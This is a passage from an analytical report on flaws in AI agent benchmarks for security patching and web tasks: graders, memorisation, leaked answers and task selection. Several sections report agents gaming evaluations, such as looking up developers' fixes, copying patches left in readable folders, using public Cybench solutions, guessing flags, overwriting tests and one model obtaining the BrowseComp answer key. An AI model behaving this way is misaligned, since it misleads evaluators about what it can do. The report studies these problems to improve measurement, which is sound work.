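A maintainer can't learn from scores alone what to look for in a patch that has passed. In its study of the contest crashes, Team Atlanta read all 145 wrong patches that had passed every automatic check. They came from 34 of the 63 crashes, so no wrong patch passed for the other 29. Some patches had more than one fault, so the fault counts add up to 155.

| What was wrong | Count | Example |
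|---|---|---|
| The patch changed or broke normal behaviour | 55 | It added a missing check but also an early exit that skipped later steps |
| It treated the symptom | 38 | It enlarged a buffer instead of correcting the size calculation |
| Its check was too weak or incomplete | 28 | It limited memory requests but still allowed huge ones |
| It used the wrong function or data type | 15 | It relied on a length that an attacker could set |
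| It used the wrong kind of defence | 15 | It restricted a dangerous feature that it should have switched off |
| Reviewers disagreed | 4 | The patch was reasonable but imperfect |

Changed behaviour is the largest group in Team Atlanta's list, as it was among Codex's failures on PatchBench, but most of the entries concern security. The 96 entries in the middle four groups describe patches that missed the cause or protected against it badly. A maintainer who merged such a patch might close the report even though an attacker could still use the flaw.

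The length example comes from Wireshark, a program that analyses network traffic. One of its functions returns the length stated in a network packet. Many agents kept using that number to decide how much memory to handle, even though the packet's sender can choose it. The Heartbleed bug also came from trusting a length supplied by the sender.

Many agents chose the wrong kind of defence in a task based on Log4j, a Java library for recording what a program does. Log4j could look up information elsewhere while it wrote a message, which gave attackers a way in. The agents allowed these lookups only over certain protocols, but Team Atlanta judged that the right fix was to disable them completely. The agents' code may look careful, so a reviewer needs to know how people attack such software to see why it is unsafe.

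### Valid fixes that strict checks reject

The stricter checks also fail some correct patches, sometimes for reasons that have nothing to do with the patch. Le and colleagues describe one such case from Fiber, a framework for building websites in Go. Claude Code fixed the flaw correctly and expanded an existing test to cover it, as its instructions required. The developers had changed the same test in their own fix. When the grader tried to insert the developers' version, it could not find the lines it needed, so it recorded a failure without running the test.

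Collisions like this affected up to about 32% of the bugs in a complete run. That would be enough to distort any comparison between models, especially since an agent that writes tests is more likely to cause a collision. In the current version of their grader, Le and colleagues restore the original test files before adding the developers' tests. They found no such protection in SWE-bench, the best-known benchmark for repairing ordinary software bugs.

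A test can also be too narrow. Gatti Pinheiro built his benchmark, CVE-Bench, from 20 flaws in Python projects. Many of the developers' fixes came without tests, so he had a Claude Sonnet model write the tests and kept only those that failed on the vulnerable version and passed on the fixed one. In May 2026, he found that five of these tests rejected valid fixes that differed from the developers'. After he corrected them, the models' scores rose by three to seven points.

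The ranking of the five models stayed the same, but some differences between them that might have been due to chance became statistically significant. Gatti Pinheiro's procedure had shown only that each test accepted one correct fix, not that it would accept others. Tests written by the software's own developers can have the same problem, since developers usually write them with a particular fix in mind.

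AutoPatchBench, a benchmark of 136 flaws that Meta (2025) released, compares patches very strictly. A debugger runs the agent's version and the reference version on the same inputs and, after the patched code has run, compares the values inside the two programs, including temporary variables. Shen and colleagues object that two programs can behave identically even when their internal values differ. If one correct patch cleared a temporary variable and another left it alone, the comparison could count the difference as an error. PatchBench therefore compares what the program produces at the end.

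Meta tested its method on 44 patches that had survived ten minutes of fuzzing. Security experts rejected 39 of them and accepted five. The comparison accepted the same five but also let through seven of the wrong ones. It made no false rejections, but five correct patches are too few to establish that it rarely makes them. If the method wrongly rejected 45% of correct patches, it would still accept five out of five about one time in twenty:

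$$(1 - 0.45)^5 \approx 0.05 .$$

Shen and colleagues' objection is sound in principle, but nobody has measured how often it matters. Meta's sample better supports the opposite worry, that even this comparison is too lenient.

Even when a comparison reveals a difference, it may be unclear which program is right. In the audit of 877 patches for ordinary bugs, reviewers looked at 77 of the patches whose output differed from the reference. They judged 22 wrong and four correct, and couldn't decide on the other 51. Sometimes nobody had specified what the program should do with the input. In other cases, the developers' patch might have changed something by accident, so an agent's patch could differ from it without being worse.

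Opus 4.7's two scores in Le and colleagues' experiment differ by 33 bugs, probably for several reasons. Some patches may have left the flaw open. Others may have closed it but changed a feature, as the tool's patch for `range()` did, or fixed it in a way the developers' test didn't allow for. Le and colleagues suggest treating the developers' test score as a lower bound on patch quality. This bound is only approximate, because some patches that pass such tests have other faults, such as unnecessary complexity.

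Maintainers can't run the strictest automatic checks on a patch for a newly discovered flaw, because no reference patch exists yet and the developers haven't written a test for the fix. Shen and colleagues suggest comparing how the patched and vulnerable programs behave on harmless inputs instead. This would reveal deleted features and accidental changes, but it would also flag changes that a correct patch has to make, so someone would have to read the patch to tell the necessary changes from the mistakes.

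## Memorised fixes and leaked answers

Graders usually treat the developers' patch as correct, so even the strictest grader will accept a copy of it. An agent that has copied the patch can therefore pass without being able to repair the flaw itself.

A benchmark's answers can help an agent in three ways. The model may have seen them in training. The agent may find them during the test, on the web or in a file on its own machine. Or the developers may have adjusted their system to the benchmark's tasks or websites. Each needs its own evidence, because removing internet access does not stop an agent from remembering a fix, and an agent with access can look up a fix that appeared after the model's training ended. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) also considers whether the scaffold puts the answer into the prompt.

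### How closely patches match the developers' own

Shen and colleagues looked for signs of memorisation in patches for SEC-bench, whose flaws and fixes are all public. One flaw was in OpenEXR, a library for image files. The developers had fixed it with a boundary check that prints an error message. Codex added the same check in the same place, with the same return value, but worded the message differently, added a comment and changed the limit of a loop. These small differences can make two nearly identical patches look unrelated in a plain text comparison.

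The team therefore designed a similarity measure called DiffBLEU. Write $\Delta_r$ for the developers' patch, $\Delta_c$ for the agent's patch, and $C_r$ and $C_c$ for the code around them. Then

$$\text{DiffBLEU} = 0.3\,\text{BLEU}(\Delta_r,\Delta_c) + 0.3\,\text{BLEU}_w(\Delta_r,\Delta_c) + 0.2\,\text{Match}_{ast}(C_r,C_c) + 0.2\,\text{Match}_{df}(C_r,C_c).$$

BLEU measures how many short sequences of symbols in the agent's patch also occur in the developers' patch. $\text{BLEU}_w$ does the same but gives more weight to programming keywords such as `if` and `return`. $\text{Match}_{ast}$ compares the structure of the code that controls when the changed lines run, and $\text{Match}_{df}$ compares how values pass between the variables involved. Before computing BLEU and $\text{BLEU}_w$, the software separates added lines from removed ones, deletes comments and replaces literal values, such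 as the text of an error message, with placeholders.

Shen and colleagues count a patch as memorised if its score is above 0.75. Two patches with identical changed lines get 0.6 from the first two parts, so they reach the threshold if the surrounding code has an average match of only 0.375.

To set the threshold, the team had the model Kimi K2.6 write patches for 100 flaws from the ARVO collection. Three security researchers judged by majority vote whether each patch was substantially similar to the developers' patch. The team then tested the threshold on another 100 flaws. DiffBLEU flagged no patch that the researchers considered different, and only 1.1% of the patches it didn't flag were similar. With one patch per flaw, 1.1% must mean one miss among roughly 90 unflagged patches, so the finding of no false alarms is based on only about ten flagged patches. The researchers judged only similarity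 because they had no way of knowing whether Kimi had memorised the developers' patches.

The main study covered 300 SEC-bench tasks in two set-ups. In one, a model received the code that the developers later changed, along with some definitions, and wrote a patch without running anything. In the other, an agent had the whole repository and the proof of concept (PoC), and could compile and test its patch.

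| Model | Close matches, model alone | Close matches, agent with the repository |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.3% | 22.0% (Codex) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.7% | 27.7% (Claude Code) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 13.0% | 24.3% (OpenHands) |
| Average | 11% | 25% |

Shen and colleagues suggest that the repository gives the model more context, which helps it recall the fix. But an agent that can test its patches will also produce more correct ones, and correct fixes for the same flaw tend to look alike. The agent can also see how the project normally handles errors and follow its conventions. Some agents may have looked up the fix. The team says it switched off web tools for the PatchBench runs, but doesn't say so for the SEC-bench study.

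### Why a match doesn't prove memory

If a program reads item `i` from a list of length `n` without checking that `i` is smaller than `n`, many programmers would add the line `if (i >= n) return -1;`, and DiffBLEU would probably classify all of their patches as memorised. The placeholders can also hide real differences. If they replace numbers as well as text, a patch that enlarges a buffer to 128 bytes looks the same as one that enlarges it to 256.

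A match is better evidence of memorisation when the patch contains several details that the fix didn't require, such as an oddly named helper function or an unrelated change the developers made at the same time. DiffBLEU doesn't distinguish these from obvious choices. It can also miss memorisation, because a model may have memorised the idea behind a fix but write it differently, or have memorised only which file to change. The true share of patches that depend on memorisation could therefore be lower or higher than 25%.

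A good control would be to run the same agents on flaws whose fixes appeared after the models' training ended. If a quarter of the agents' patches also matched the published fixes there, most of the matches on SEC-bench would probably be obvious fixes rather than memorised ones.

Shen and colleagues say that they do not try to prove other forms of contamination, because developers keep their training data secret, and that the study isn't meant to identify particular memorised data. But elsewhere they call every patch above the threshold "memorized". Their results support the claim that agents often produce patches very close to fixes they could have seen in training, though they don't establish that one patch in four came from memory.

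Close matches also can't explain most of SEC-bench's high scores. Codex passed 97.3% of the tasks, or 292 out of 300, and 22.0% of its patches, or 66, closely matched the developers'. Even if all 66 passed, its success rate on the remaining tasks would be

$$\frac{292-66}{300-66} = \frac{226}{234} \approx 96.6\%.$$

Codex may have remembered parts of other fixes too, but SEC-bench's lenient grader is a more likely reason for such a high score.

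Remembering a fix isn't necessarily a fault in ordinary work. *Recall not reasoning*, an article by the security company Endor Labs, points out that human developers also rely on what they have seen before. But a newly discovered flaw has no published fix to remember, so a benchmark of old flaws may overstate how well an agent will handle new ones.

### Fixes found during the test

When an agent looks up an answer, the lookup usually appears in its log, so this kind of leak is easier to document than memorisation. Le and colleagues describe three cases, all involving Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

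In the first, the agent had to repair xz, a Go compression package with a function that could be made to read unlimited input. After reading the bug description, the agent fetched four web pages, the last of which was the developers' fix. It then wrote a patch that followed the same approach and passed both the PoC check and the developers' new test.

The second case involved the version history, the record of every change to a project. Le and colleagues deliberately left the full history in place for a flaw in bluemonday, which removes dangerous code from web pages. The bug description mentioned an earlier, related problem. The agent searched the history for that problem, found a commit with the same change the new flaw needed, and followed it almost line by line. Le and colleagues point out that a human developer would sensibly do the same. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*,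 by the AI company Poolside, reports a similar leak on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of ordinary software repairs. Poolside removed the history outside the current branch from the test files and proposed the change to the benchmark's developers.

In the third case, the test software had put the official patch for a flaw in PHP in a folder that the agent could read, alongside the build instructions it needed. The agent's edits were identical to that patch. Le and colleagues had made this mistake in an earlier version of their set-up and recreated it for the study. They estimate that it can affect about 5% of the bugs in a complete run.

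Similar leaks have affected Cybench, because many competitors and organisers publish solutions after a hacking competition ends. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman searched old test logs at CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They used a language model to find suspicious attempts, and people checked the successful ones. CAISI found that GPT-5 had used an online solution to solve a Cybench challenge three times and o3 once. Agents also found a flag accidentally left in a configuration file. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of ordinary software repairs, o3 twice read a newer version of the code it was meant to fix.

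Agents used the online solutions in at least 0.3% of CAISI's Cybench logs, and the newer code in at least 0.1% of its SWE-bench Verified logs. Failed shortcuts were much more common. All 14 models whose logs CAISI checked for flag guessing tried it on at least one Cybench task, but none guessed correctly.

*Every Model Cheats* (2026) cites an audit that found a higher rate than CAISI's 0.3%. In 16 of 464 successful Cybench attempts (3.4%), the agent had used a public solution or overwritten a test. This is a share of successes, whereas CAISI's figure is a share of all logs, and the models may also differ. If 3.4% of the successes behind a score of 93% were invalid, the score would fall by about three points, so cheating on that scale can't explain the rise from 17.5%.

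However, more capable agents may find more answers. GPT-5 found them more often than its predecessor, o3. Searching online for solutions was among the common shortcuts in UK AISI's tests of newer models, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Some graders also accept attempts in which the agent hasn't done the task. Hamin and Edelman found this in 4.8% of logs on one exploit benchmark.

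Blocking internet access prevents agents from looking up solutions, but a model can still reproduce solutions from its training data. The training data of recent models could include many of the published solutions to Cybench's challenges. Outsiders can't check how much memorisation contributed to the perfect scores of 2026, because the logs record which pages an agent opened but not whether its model had memorised a solution.

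### Answers on the live web

On a self-hosted site, the tester can block outside pages without changing the task. But on the live web, as Dong and colleagues note, looking things up is part of the skill being tested. An agent is doing its job when it finds a fact on an airline's website, but not when it finds the same fact in a published copy of the benchmark.

NIST, the US standards agency to which CAISI belongs, reports that the company Scale AI caught models looking up benchmark answers online. When Scale AI blocked Hugging Face, which hosts many benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%. *Every Model Cheats* cites a finding that agents with web search locate the answers to about 3% of benchmark questions. If both figures come from the same tests, the 15% drop must apply only to the affected questions, because looking up 3% of the answers couldn't raise the overall score that much.

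Leaked answers had little effect on Claude Opus 4.6's score on BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption* describes how the model worked out which benchmark it was taking and obtained the complete answer key. Anthropic later flagged 11 answers that its multi-agent system had reached in unintended ways. When it blocked the leaks and reran those questions, the system still answered eight correctly. The other three lowered the score from 86.81% to 86.57%.

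This correction is more informative than marking all 11 answers wrong, because it shows what the system could do without the leak. In its single-agent test, Anthropic flagged only three answers and marked them wrong. That score also fell by 0.24 points, although the agent might have answered some of the three correctly on a second attempt. Both corrections are accurate only if Anthropic found all the leaks, and its first search had missed these.

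### Developing a system on the test itself

A team can raise its score by adjusting its software to the benchmark's tasks, without giving the model any answers, as IBM did with CUGA. Dong and colleagues list such tuning among the ways a benchmark can become contaminated.

Site-specific tuning can be fair, as when a company wants an agent for its own online shop and teaches it where the menus are. But the resulting score doesn't predict how the agent will do on a website it wasn't prepared for. This limitation applies to the scores of SteP, Operator, CUGA and OpAgent, whose prompts contain hints about WebArena's sites.

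A developer could also train a model on WebArena's websites, which anyone can download, or on imitations of them. The model would learn how the shop and the forum work without seeing any of the 812 tasks, so a search for leaked answers would find nothing. A tester would need to give the agent new tasks on the same sites to see whether it had learned the old tasks, and similar tasks on unfamiliar sites to see whether it had learned the sites. WebArena-Pro can't separate these effects because both its tasks and its sites are new.

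Tuning can also happen through the logs of earlier tests. Le and colleagues note that developers increasingly train models on attempts that passed a benchmark. If the grader passed a bad patch, the model learns from it. Even a correct patch may give the model the solution to a task that later appears in its own test.

### Old flaws in new code

One remedy is to change old tasks so that the published answer no longer fits. For PatchBench, Shen and colleagues reversed each official fix to get a code change that puts the flaw back. They then searched the project's history for the newest version in which this change still worked. The program had to compile, the old PoC had to trigger the same sanitizer error, and the old fix had to stop it.

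A model that remembered the old fix could still repeat it, so the team rewrote the code around the flaw without changing what it did. They renamed variables, restructured loops, swapped blocks and operands, and inserted confusing extra code. They also made one larger change to each affected piece of code, such as moving a condition into its own function, and repaired by hand anything the rewriting broke.

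Of the 213 patches from each agent on the finished benchmark, DiffBLEU flagged none from Codex, three from Claude Code (1.4%) and two from OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash (0.9%). The rewriting made copying rare, but the drop doesn't show that the matches on SEC-bench came from memory. PatchBench contains only flaws whose fix is far from the crash, and about 40% of the patches scored zero, which Shen and colleagues interpret as changes in entirely different places from the reference patch. Even agents that had never seen the fixes would match less often on such tasks. For the same reason, the lower success rates on PatchBench don't measure how much memory had helped before.

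A model can also remember what was wrong and apply the same idea to the rewritten code. With the mruby flaw from SEC-bench, for instance, it might recall that the compiler miscounts the values in a function call, even if the variables have new names. The inserted code may also make a task harder in ways that real software wouldn't.

### Newer flaws and private tasks

Testing agents on flaws discovered after the model's training ended avoids the problem of memory more completely. A study called CTFusion tested agents in live hacking competitions, and *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) summarises its results. Agents solved 14.4% of the challenges in an older benchmark, NYU CTF Bench, but only 6.3% of the live ones. The older challenges may have been easier, so we can't attribute the whole gap to memory. In the same study, web search raised one agent's score from 12.59% to 24.07%.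 Several of the agent's flags came from public solutions, but web search can also help in legitimate ways, such as by finding a program's documentation.

The AIxCC flaws were new to the systems in the 2025 final, but the models that Team Atlanta tested on them in February 2026 could have seen material from the contest in training. A benchmark that keeps replacing its tasks avoids this problem, but its score may then change because the tasks got easier or harder, rather than because the agents got better.

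Developers can also keep tasks private. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026), in *CWE-bench*, planted new flaws in real software, published 100 of the tasks and kept 150 private. Agents had no internet access except to connect to their model. The graders reject the published fix for the project's original flaw.

Across 11 agents, success rates on the public and private tasks differed by an average of 2.7 points, regardless of which was higher. Five agents did better on the private tasks, including Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 6.3 points higher on them. Hy4 Preview scored 7.8 points higher on the public tasks. If gaps in opposite directions cancel out, the average advantage on the public tasks is only about 0.7 points.

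The comparison is too small to detect a modest leak. For Claude Opus 5.5, the success rate per task has a standard deviation of about 0.4, so the standard error of the difference between the two sets is

$$0.4 \times \sqrt{\frac{1}{100}+\frac{1}{150}} \approx 0.05,$$

or five percentage points. Its scores on the two sets differ by just 0.2 points, but the 95% interval runs from about ten points in favour of the private set to ten in favour of the public one. The results make a very large public advantage unlikely for this model, but not one of a few points.

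We can also infer little from the small gap about what will happen once the public tasks have been online for a while. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues apparently released them only with the paper, so the models could not have learned them beforehand. The result mainly suggests that the two sets are about equally difficult, which makes them a useful baseline. If later models do much better on the public set alone, the published solutions will be a likely reason.

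The public and private sets both use existing open-source projects, and a model may have memorised a project's original code. It could then find a planted flaw by spotting where the code differs from the original. This would help equally on both sets, so comparing their scores can't reveal it.

Private tasks are also harder for outsiders to check. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues published the graders, reference patches and 4,400 attempts for the public tasks, so anyone can look for mistakes, but a future model could also train on them. NIST suggests that developers could share solutions only on request, so that reviewers could use them but they wouldn't be on the open web. Even a private task isn't entirely private when the model runs on a company's servers, because the agent has to send that company the instructions and the code it reads.

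## Which tasks are chosen and what they leave out

Private tasks guard against leaks, but they may still differ a lot from the work people want agents to do. Benchmark developers need tasks that they can repeat, grade automatically, build in a reasonable time, and run without breaking the law or harming anyone. Each requirement excludes some kinds of work. Most developers face the same requirements, so many benchmarks leave out the same kinds of work.

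| Requirement | Web tasks it tends to exclude | Security tasks it tends to exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatable | Anything that depends on today's prices or stock, and sites that block robots | Responding to an attack in progress |
| Automatically gradable | Unclear requests and matters of taste | Deciding which flaw is most urgent, and flaws that no test attack can confirm |
| Quick to build | Long jobs across many sites | Flaws in software that is hard to install |
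| Safe and legal | Payments, bookings and messages to strangers | Changes to a company's live systems |

### How 1,000 flaws became 230

To select flaws for PatchEval, a benchmark of repairs in Python, JavaScript and Go, Wei and colleagues started with 943 types of weakness from the CWE list. They kept the 110 that each had more than 100 catalogued flaws, then dropped types that didn't apply to all three languages or had fewer than ten flaws with a public patch. This left 65 types, from which they collected 1,000 flaws.

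To test patches by running the software, the team also needed a working PoC for each flaw. They found public PoCs for 442 flaws and got 192 of them running within a limit of two hours each. Many of the others failed because nobody had fully documented the software environment they needed. For the remaining 558 flaws, the team tried to write PoCs themselves under the same time limit and succeeded with only 38. The final benchmark therefore has 230 flaws whose patches it can test this way, or 23% of the collection.

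Flaws with a public PoC got through this last stage 43% of the time, compared with 7% for flaws without one. The benchmark therefore favours well-documented flaws in software that is easy to install. These flaws may also be easier to repair, since good documentation can help an agent as well as a researcher. But we can't check this by running patches for the other 770 flaws, because they have no working PoC.

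### What web benchmarks leave out

On both WebArena and WebArena-Pro, the test software logs in before the agent takes over. A real assistant may have to deal with an expired password or a code sent to the user's phone. Testing this on a live site would require real accounts, and many sites forbid automated use.

Some sites also block agents before they can start. *Back to Basics* (2026) describes an agent that doesn't try to get past bot checks. On one of WebVoyager's 15 sites, 93% of 86 attempts ended with the agent reporting such a check. The developers removed the tasks that were blocked, impossible or out of date, which reduced the benchmark from 643 tasks to 536. The agent's score rose from 60.3% to 69.2%, although its behaviour was the same:

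$$\frac{388}{643} = 60.3\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{371}{536} = 69.2\%.$$

The agent had passed only 17 of the 107 removed tasks, so removing them raised its score. The higher score is better for comparing agents' skill, since no agent could have completed most of the removed tasks from that network, but it overstates how often the agent could help a user. On Online-Mind2Web, the same agent's score rose only from 25.7% to 26.1% when the developers removed 20 blocked tasks.

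Most live benchmarks avoid purchases and bookings because a mistake could cost someone money. *ClawBench* (2026) instead includes 153 everyday tasks on 144 live platforms, such as purchases, reservations and applications. The agent works on the real site, but the test software intercepts the final request before it reaches the company's server, so the agent can fill in an order without buying anything. This method can't test what happens after the final click, when the site might reject the card or sell the last seat to someone else.

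Benchmark instructions are also clearer than many real requests. To collect more realistic instructions for *RealWebAssist*, Ye, Shi and colleagues recorded ten people at a US university as each spent 40 minutes telling a human assistant what to do on a computer. In the paper's main example, a shopper asks the assistant to click on the cheapest product, check the reviews, and then "go back and select the one to the right". The last instruction only makes sense if the assistant remembers which product was the cheapest.

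The resulting benchmark has 1,885 instructions in 107 tasks. The model receives a screenshot and a record of earlier steps, then chooses where to click. A click is correct if it falls inside an area the researchers marked, and the model passes a task only if every click is correct. Ye and colleagues report that leading models struggled. But the test uses recordings, so a model can't ask the user what they meant or notice a mistake and go back.

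On other benchmarks, an agent that asks a question usually fails the task. Kerboua and colleagues found that some of the shorter attempts on WebArena-Pro ended with the agent asking for clarification or refusing the task. If the request was unclear, a user might prefer a question to a wrong guess, but both count as failures in the success rate.

Long tasks are difficult to include in benchmarks because they take time to write, run and grade. *Odysseys* (2026) has 200 long tasks based on people's real browsing sessions, which agents carry out on the live web. The tasks involve several sites, such as comparing products from different shops or planning a trip. They are graded on an average of 6.1 separate criteria each, because a single pass or fail doesn't show how far an agent got.

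### One agent, two sets of tasks

An agent's score can depend more on the tasks chosen than on the model. *WebDS* (Hsu, Yam and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 870 tasks that combine web browsing with data analysis. In one task, the agent has to download figures from the US health agency CDC, calculate the average number of people who fell ill in a given period, and post the result on a forum.

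Hsu and colleagues report in their introduction that GPT-4o, running in the popular open-source scaffold Browser Use, scores 81.1% on WebVoyager and 13.2% on WebDS. But their results table lists 12.9% for GPT-4o on WebDS, and 13.2% for Qwen2.5-72B in the same scaffold. Elsewhere in the paper, they give Browser Use's WebVoyager score as 81.9% and 89%. Despite these inconsistencies, the main result is still a drop of nearly 70 points from WebVoyager to WebDS.

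The two scores come from different testers and graders, which probably explains part of the gap. Xue and colleagues showed that a simple search agent can complete about half of WebVoyager's tasks, so scores on that benchmark start high. On WebDS, agents failed for many reasons besides the analysis. One agent looking for the American Public Transportation Association went to the website of the American Physical Therapy Association. Others kept applying a filter that didn't work.

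GPT-5.1, a newer model than GPT-4o, also scored low on WebDS, at 22.2% in Browser Use. Six people with data-science experience completed about 90% of the tasks they tried, with up to 30 minutes for each. They tried only tasks with a reference answer, so their score doesn't cover all the tasks the agents attempted.

An invented example shows how the mix of tasks can change a score while the agents stay the same. Suppose a benchmark has easy and hard tasks. Agent A completes 90% of the easy tasks and 20% of the hard ones, while Agent B completes 80% and 40%. If $w$ is the share of easy tasks, $e$ an agent's success rate on them and $h$ its success rate on the hard ones, its overall score is

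$$S = we + (1-w)h.$$

| Mix of tasks | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 80% easy, 20% hard | 76% | 72% |
| 30% easy, 70% hard | 41% | 52% |

Agent A's score falls 35 points when the benchmark contains more hard tasks, and the ranking reverses. A developer could make Agent A look better by changing only how many tasks of each kind the benchmark includes, without altering the tasks or graders themselves.

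WebArena-Pro has 300 test tasks and a separate set of 100 easier tasks for development. In the same scaffold, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.0% on the development set and 29.3% on the test set, while Claude Opus 4.7 scored 71.0% and 25.3%. If a report gave results for only one set, readers might think that Gemini could do most web tasks or that it failed at most of them, depending on which set was used.

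Kerboua and colleagues also deliberately made WebArena-Pro harder. They gave each proposed task to an agent and discarded it if the agent succeeded at the first attempt. This keeps the benchmark useful for comparing strong agents, but it removes many of the simple tasks that people might want an agent to do. An agent that scores 62.3% on the remaining tasks therefore wouldn't necessarily fail at 38% of ordinary web tasks.

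### Scores on broader web tasks

WebArena-Pro covers many more kinds of software than WebArena, with imitations of services such as Slack, Airbnb and Spotify. The top score of 62.3%, which Codex and Claude Code share, hides a difference in which tasks they completed:

| Agent | One site (204 tasks) | Several sites (96 tasks) | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT 6.1 Sol | 67.2% | 52.1% | 62.3% |
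| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5.5 | 65.7% | 55.2% | 62.3% |

Codex leads Claude Code by three tasks on single-site tasks but trails it by three on multi-site tasks, so a benchmark with only one type would change which agent ranks first. Either lead could be due to chance, but both agents do clearly worse on multi-site tasks. In one such task, another agent collected order and contact details from two applications and prepared a sales order in a third, but reached the limit of 50 actions before saving it.

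WebArena-Pro also includes 79 tasks with audio or video, which WebArena left out. Some don't require the agent to listen or watch, since Claude Opus 5.5 completed 26.6% of the 79 without access to the recordings. Kerboua and colleagues identified 43 tasks that can't be solved from titles, descriptions or preview images alone. With tools for transcribing sound and extracting images, Claude completed 18 of the 23 video tasks in this group but only three of the 20 audio tasks. Its score of 57.0% on all 79 tasks is therefore a poor measure of how well it handles audio.

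The top score on WebArena-Pro was recently much lower than 62.3%. In an earlier abstract, Kerboua and colleagues reported a best result of 37.0%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Better models don't account for all of the increase, because the test conditions changed too. In the November 2026 version, the same Gemini model scores between 29.3% and 48.0%, depending on the scaffold and tools.

WebRetriever is broader still. Dong and colleagues wrote its 1,550 tasks for about 800 live websites, many of them among the most visited in their industry. They tested whether an agent can reach the right page, whether it does better with written instructions for the site, and whether it can also extract the right answer from the page. People judged every result, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on all three tests.

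| What the agent has to do | Tasks | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the right page | 1,000 | 37.1% |
| Reach the right page with written instructions | 1,000 | 45.2% |
| Reach the right page and give the correct answer | 100 | 21.0% |

On the 100 tasks that required an answer, Gemini reached the right page 43% of the time but also answered correctly only 21% of the time. A benchmark that checked only whether it reached the page would have given it a score about twice as high.

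The WebRetriever scores are from 2025 models, so they probably underestimate current agents. For the tasks that require an answer, Dong and colleagues chose questions with a single answer that stays the same over time, such as the prerequisites for a computer science course in MIT's 2021–2022 catalogue. This excludes questions about today's prices or the best option for a particular person. They also added obstacles, such as several versions of the same document, which make these tasks harder than many everyday searches.

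### What repair benchmarks tell the agent

Most repair benchmarks start after someone has found the flaw. This matters because agents on BountyBench could patch many of the flaws they were told about but rarely found new ones.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues designed CWE-bench to test finding and repairing security flaws together. They compared it with seven other recent benchmarks, showing what each one gives the agent besides the software. Some of the counts in the comparison are their own estimates.

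| Benchmark | Tasks | Types of weakness | What the agent is given |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchEval | 230 | 39 | A description of the flaw |
| LiveCVEBench | 190 | 74 | A bug report |
| Vul4Py | 100 | 60 | The CVE entry, with the file and line |
| PatchBench | 213 | 16 | A PoC and the sanitizer's report |
| ZeroDayBench | 22 | 15 | Five levels of information |
| SecProbe | 353 | 151 | A specification of the software |
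| CyberGym-E2E | 920 | Not reported | Nothing |
| CWE-bench | 250 | 185 | A description of the system and possible threats |

An agent given a file and line number can start on the repair at once. An agent given a PoC still has to find the cause, but it can watch the program fail and check whether its patch stops the attack. A description often includes the type of flaw to look for. An agent given none of these has to decide which parts of the program to examine and recognise a flaw in them.

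Like CWE-bench, CyberGym-E2E gives the agent no information about the flaw. They differ mainly in the range of flaws they cover. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues classify CyberGym-E2E and PatchBench under only one category of the OWASP Top 10, a widely used list of security risks in web applications. Both benchmarks focus on memory errors, which sanitizers can detect automatically.

Sanitizers don't detect flaws in access control, such as the one in Lunary that let any user delete another user's project, because the program runs normally. To grade such a repair, someone has to decide who should have access and write a test for it, which takes more work than checking for a crash. This is probably one reason memory errors are so common in repair benchmarks.

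### Finding and fixing planted flaws

For each program with planted flaws, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues wrote tests of the program's normal functions and attacks that exploit the flaws. They accepted a task only if the vulnerable program failed these checks and their own repaired version passed them.

The agent receives the code and an audit request that describes the system and the threats it faces. It isn't told what type of flaw the code contains, where it is, or how many places need repair. For example, in a file server that lets users download files from a shared folder, the agent has to find and fix every function that accepts a path outside the folder, while an attacker needs only one. The agent can't disable downloads, because the program would then fail the tests of its normal behavior.

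Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues grade the final code $s_T$ with

$$R(s_T) = S(s_T) \cdot F(s_T),$$

where $S$ is 1 if the patch blocks all the test attacks and $F$ is 1 if the program still passes its functional tests. If either is 0, the attempt fails. Each attempt lasts at most an hour, and each agent made four attempts at every task.

To check the automatic graders, the team asked panels of AI agents to inspect patches, then reviewed cases where the panels and graders disagreed. If a grader had accepted an incomplete repair, the team added attacks. If it had rejected a valid repair because it looked different from the team's own, they changed the grader to test only behaviour. The panels had no part in the final scores.

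| Agent | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.1% |
| OpenCode, Muse Wonder | 66.1% |
| Antigravity, Gemini 4 Argon | 65.0% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 64.2% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 57.6% |
| OpenCode, Grok 4.7 | 54.7% |
| Five other agents | 42.0% to 47.3% |

Each score has a standard error of roughly 2.5 points, so the order of the top four agents could be due to chance, but their lead over the lowest-scoring agents is much too large to be. All but 20 of the 250 tasks were solved by at least one of the 11 agents.

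These results are much more relevant to defence than a capture-the-flag score, because the agent has to find the problem and leave the software working. They also suggest that agents no longer miss nearly every flaw, as they did on BountyBench in 2025. But CWE-bench may be easier, because its description of possible threats could help the agent decide where to look, and planted flaws could be easier to spot than flaws that experienced developers have overlooked for years.

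The pass rate doesn't show whether a failed agent missed the flaw or found it and repaired it badly. An attempt also counts as a failure if the model's provider refuses the request, for example because a safety filter mistakes the audit for an attack. Counting refusals as failures is reasonable for someone choosing a product, but it means the score doesn't measure technical ability alone.

### How the types of flaw affect the score

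CWE-bench scores depend on the mix of flaws tested, just as web navigation scores depend on the mix of easy and hard tasks. GPT-6 Astra scored 79.5% on tasks about cryptography and secrets, compared with 64.2% overall. The best score by any agent was 59.8% on authentication and login sessions, and 58.3% on how programs handle requests from untrusted sources.

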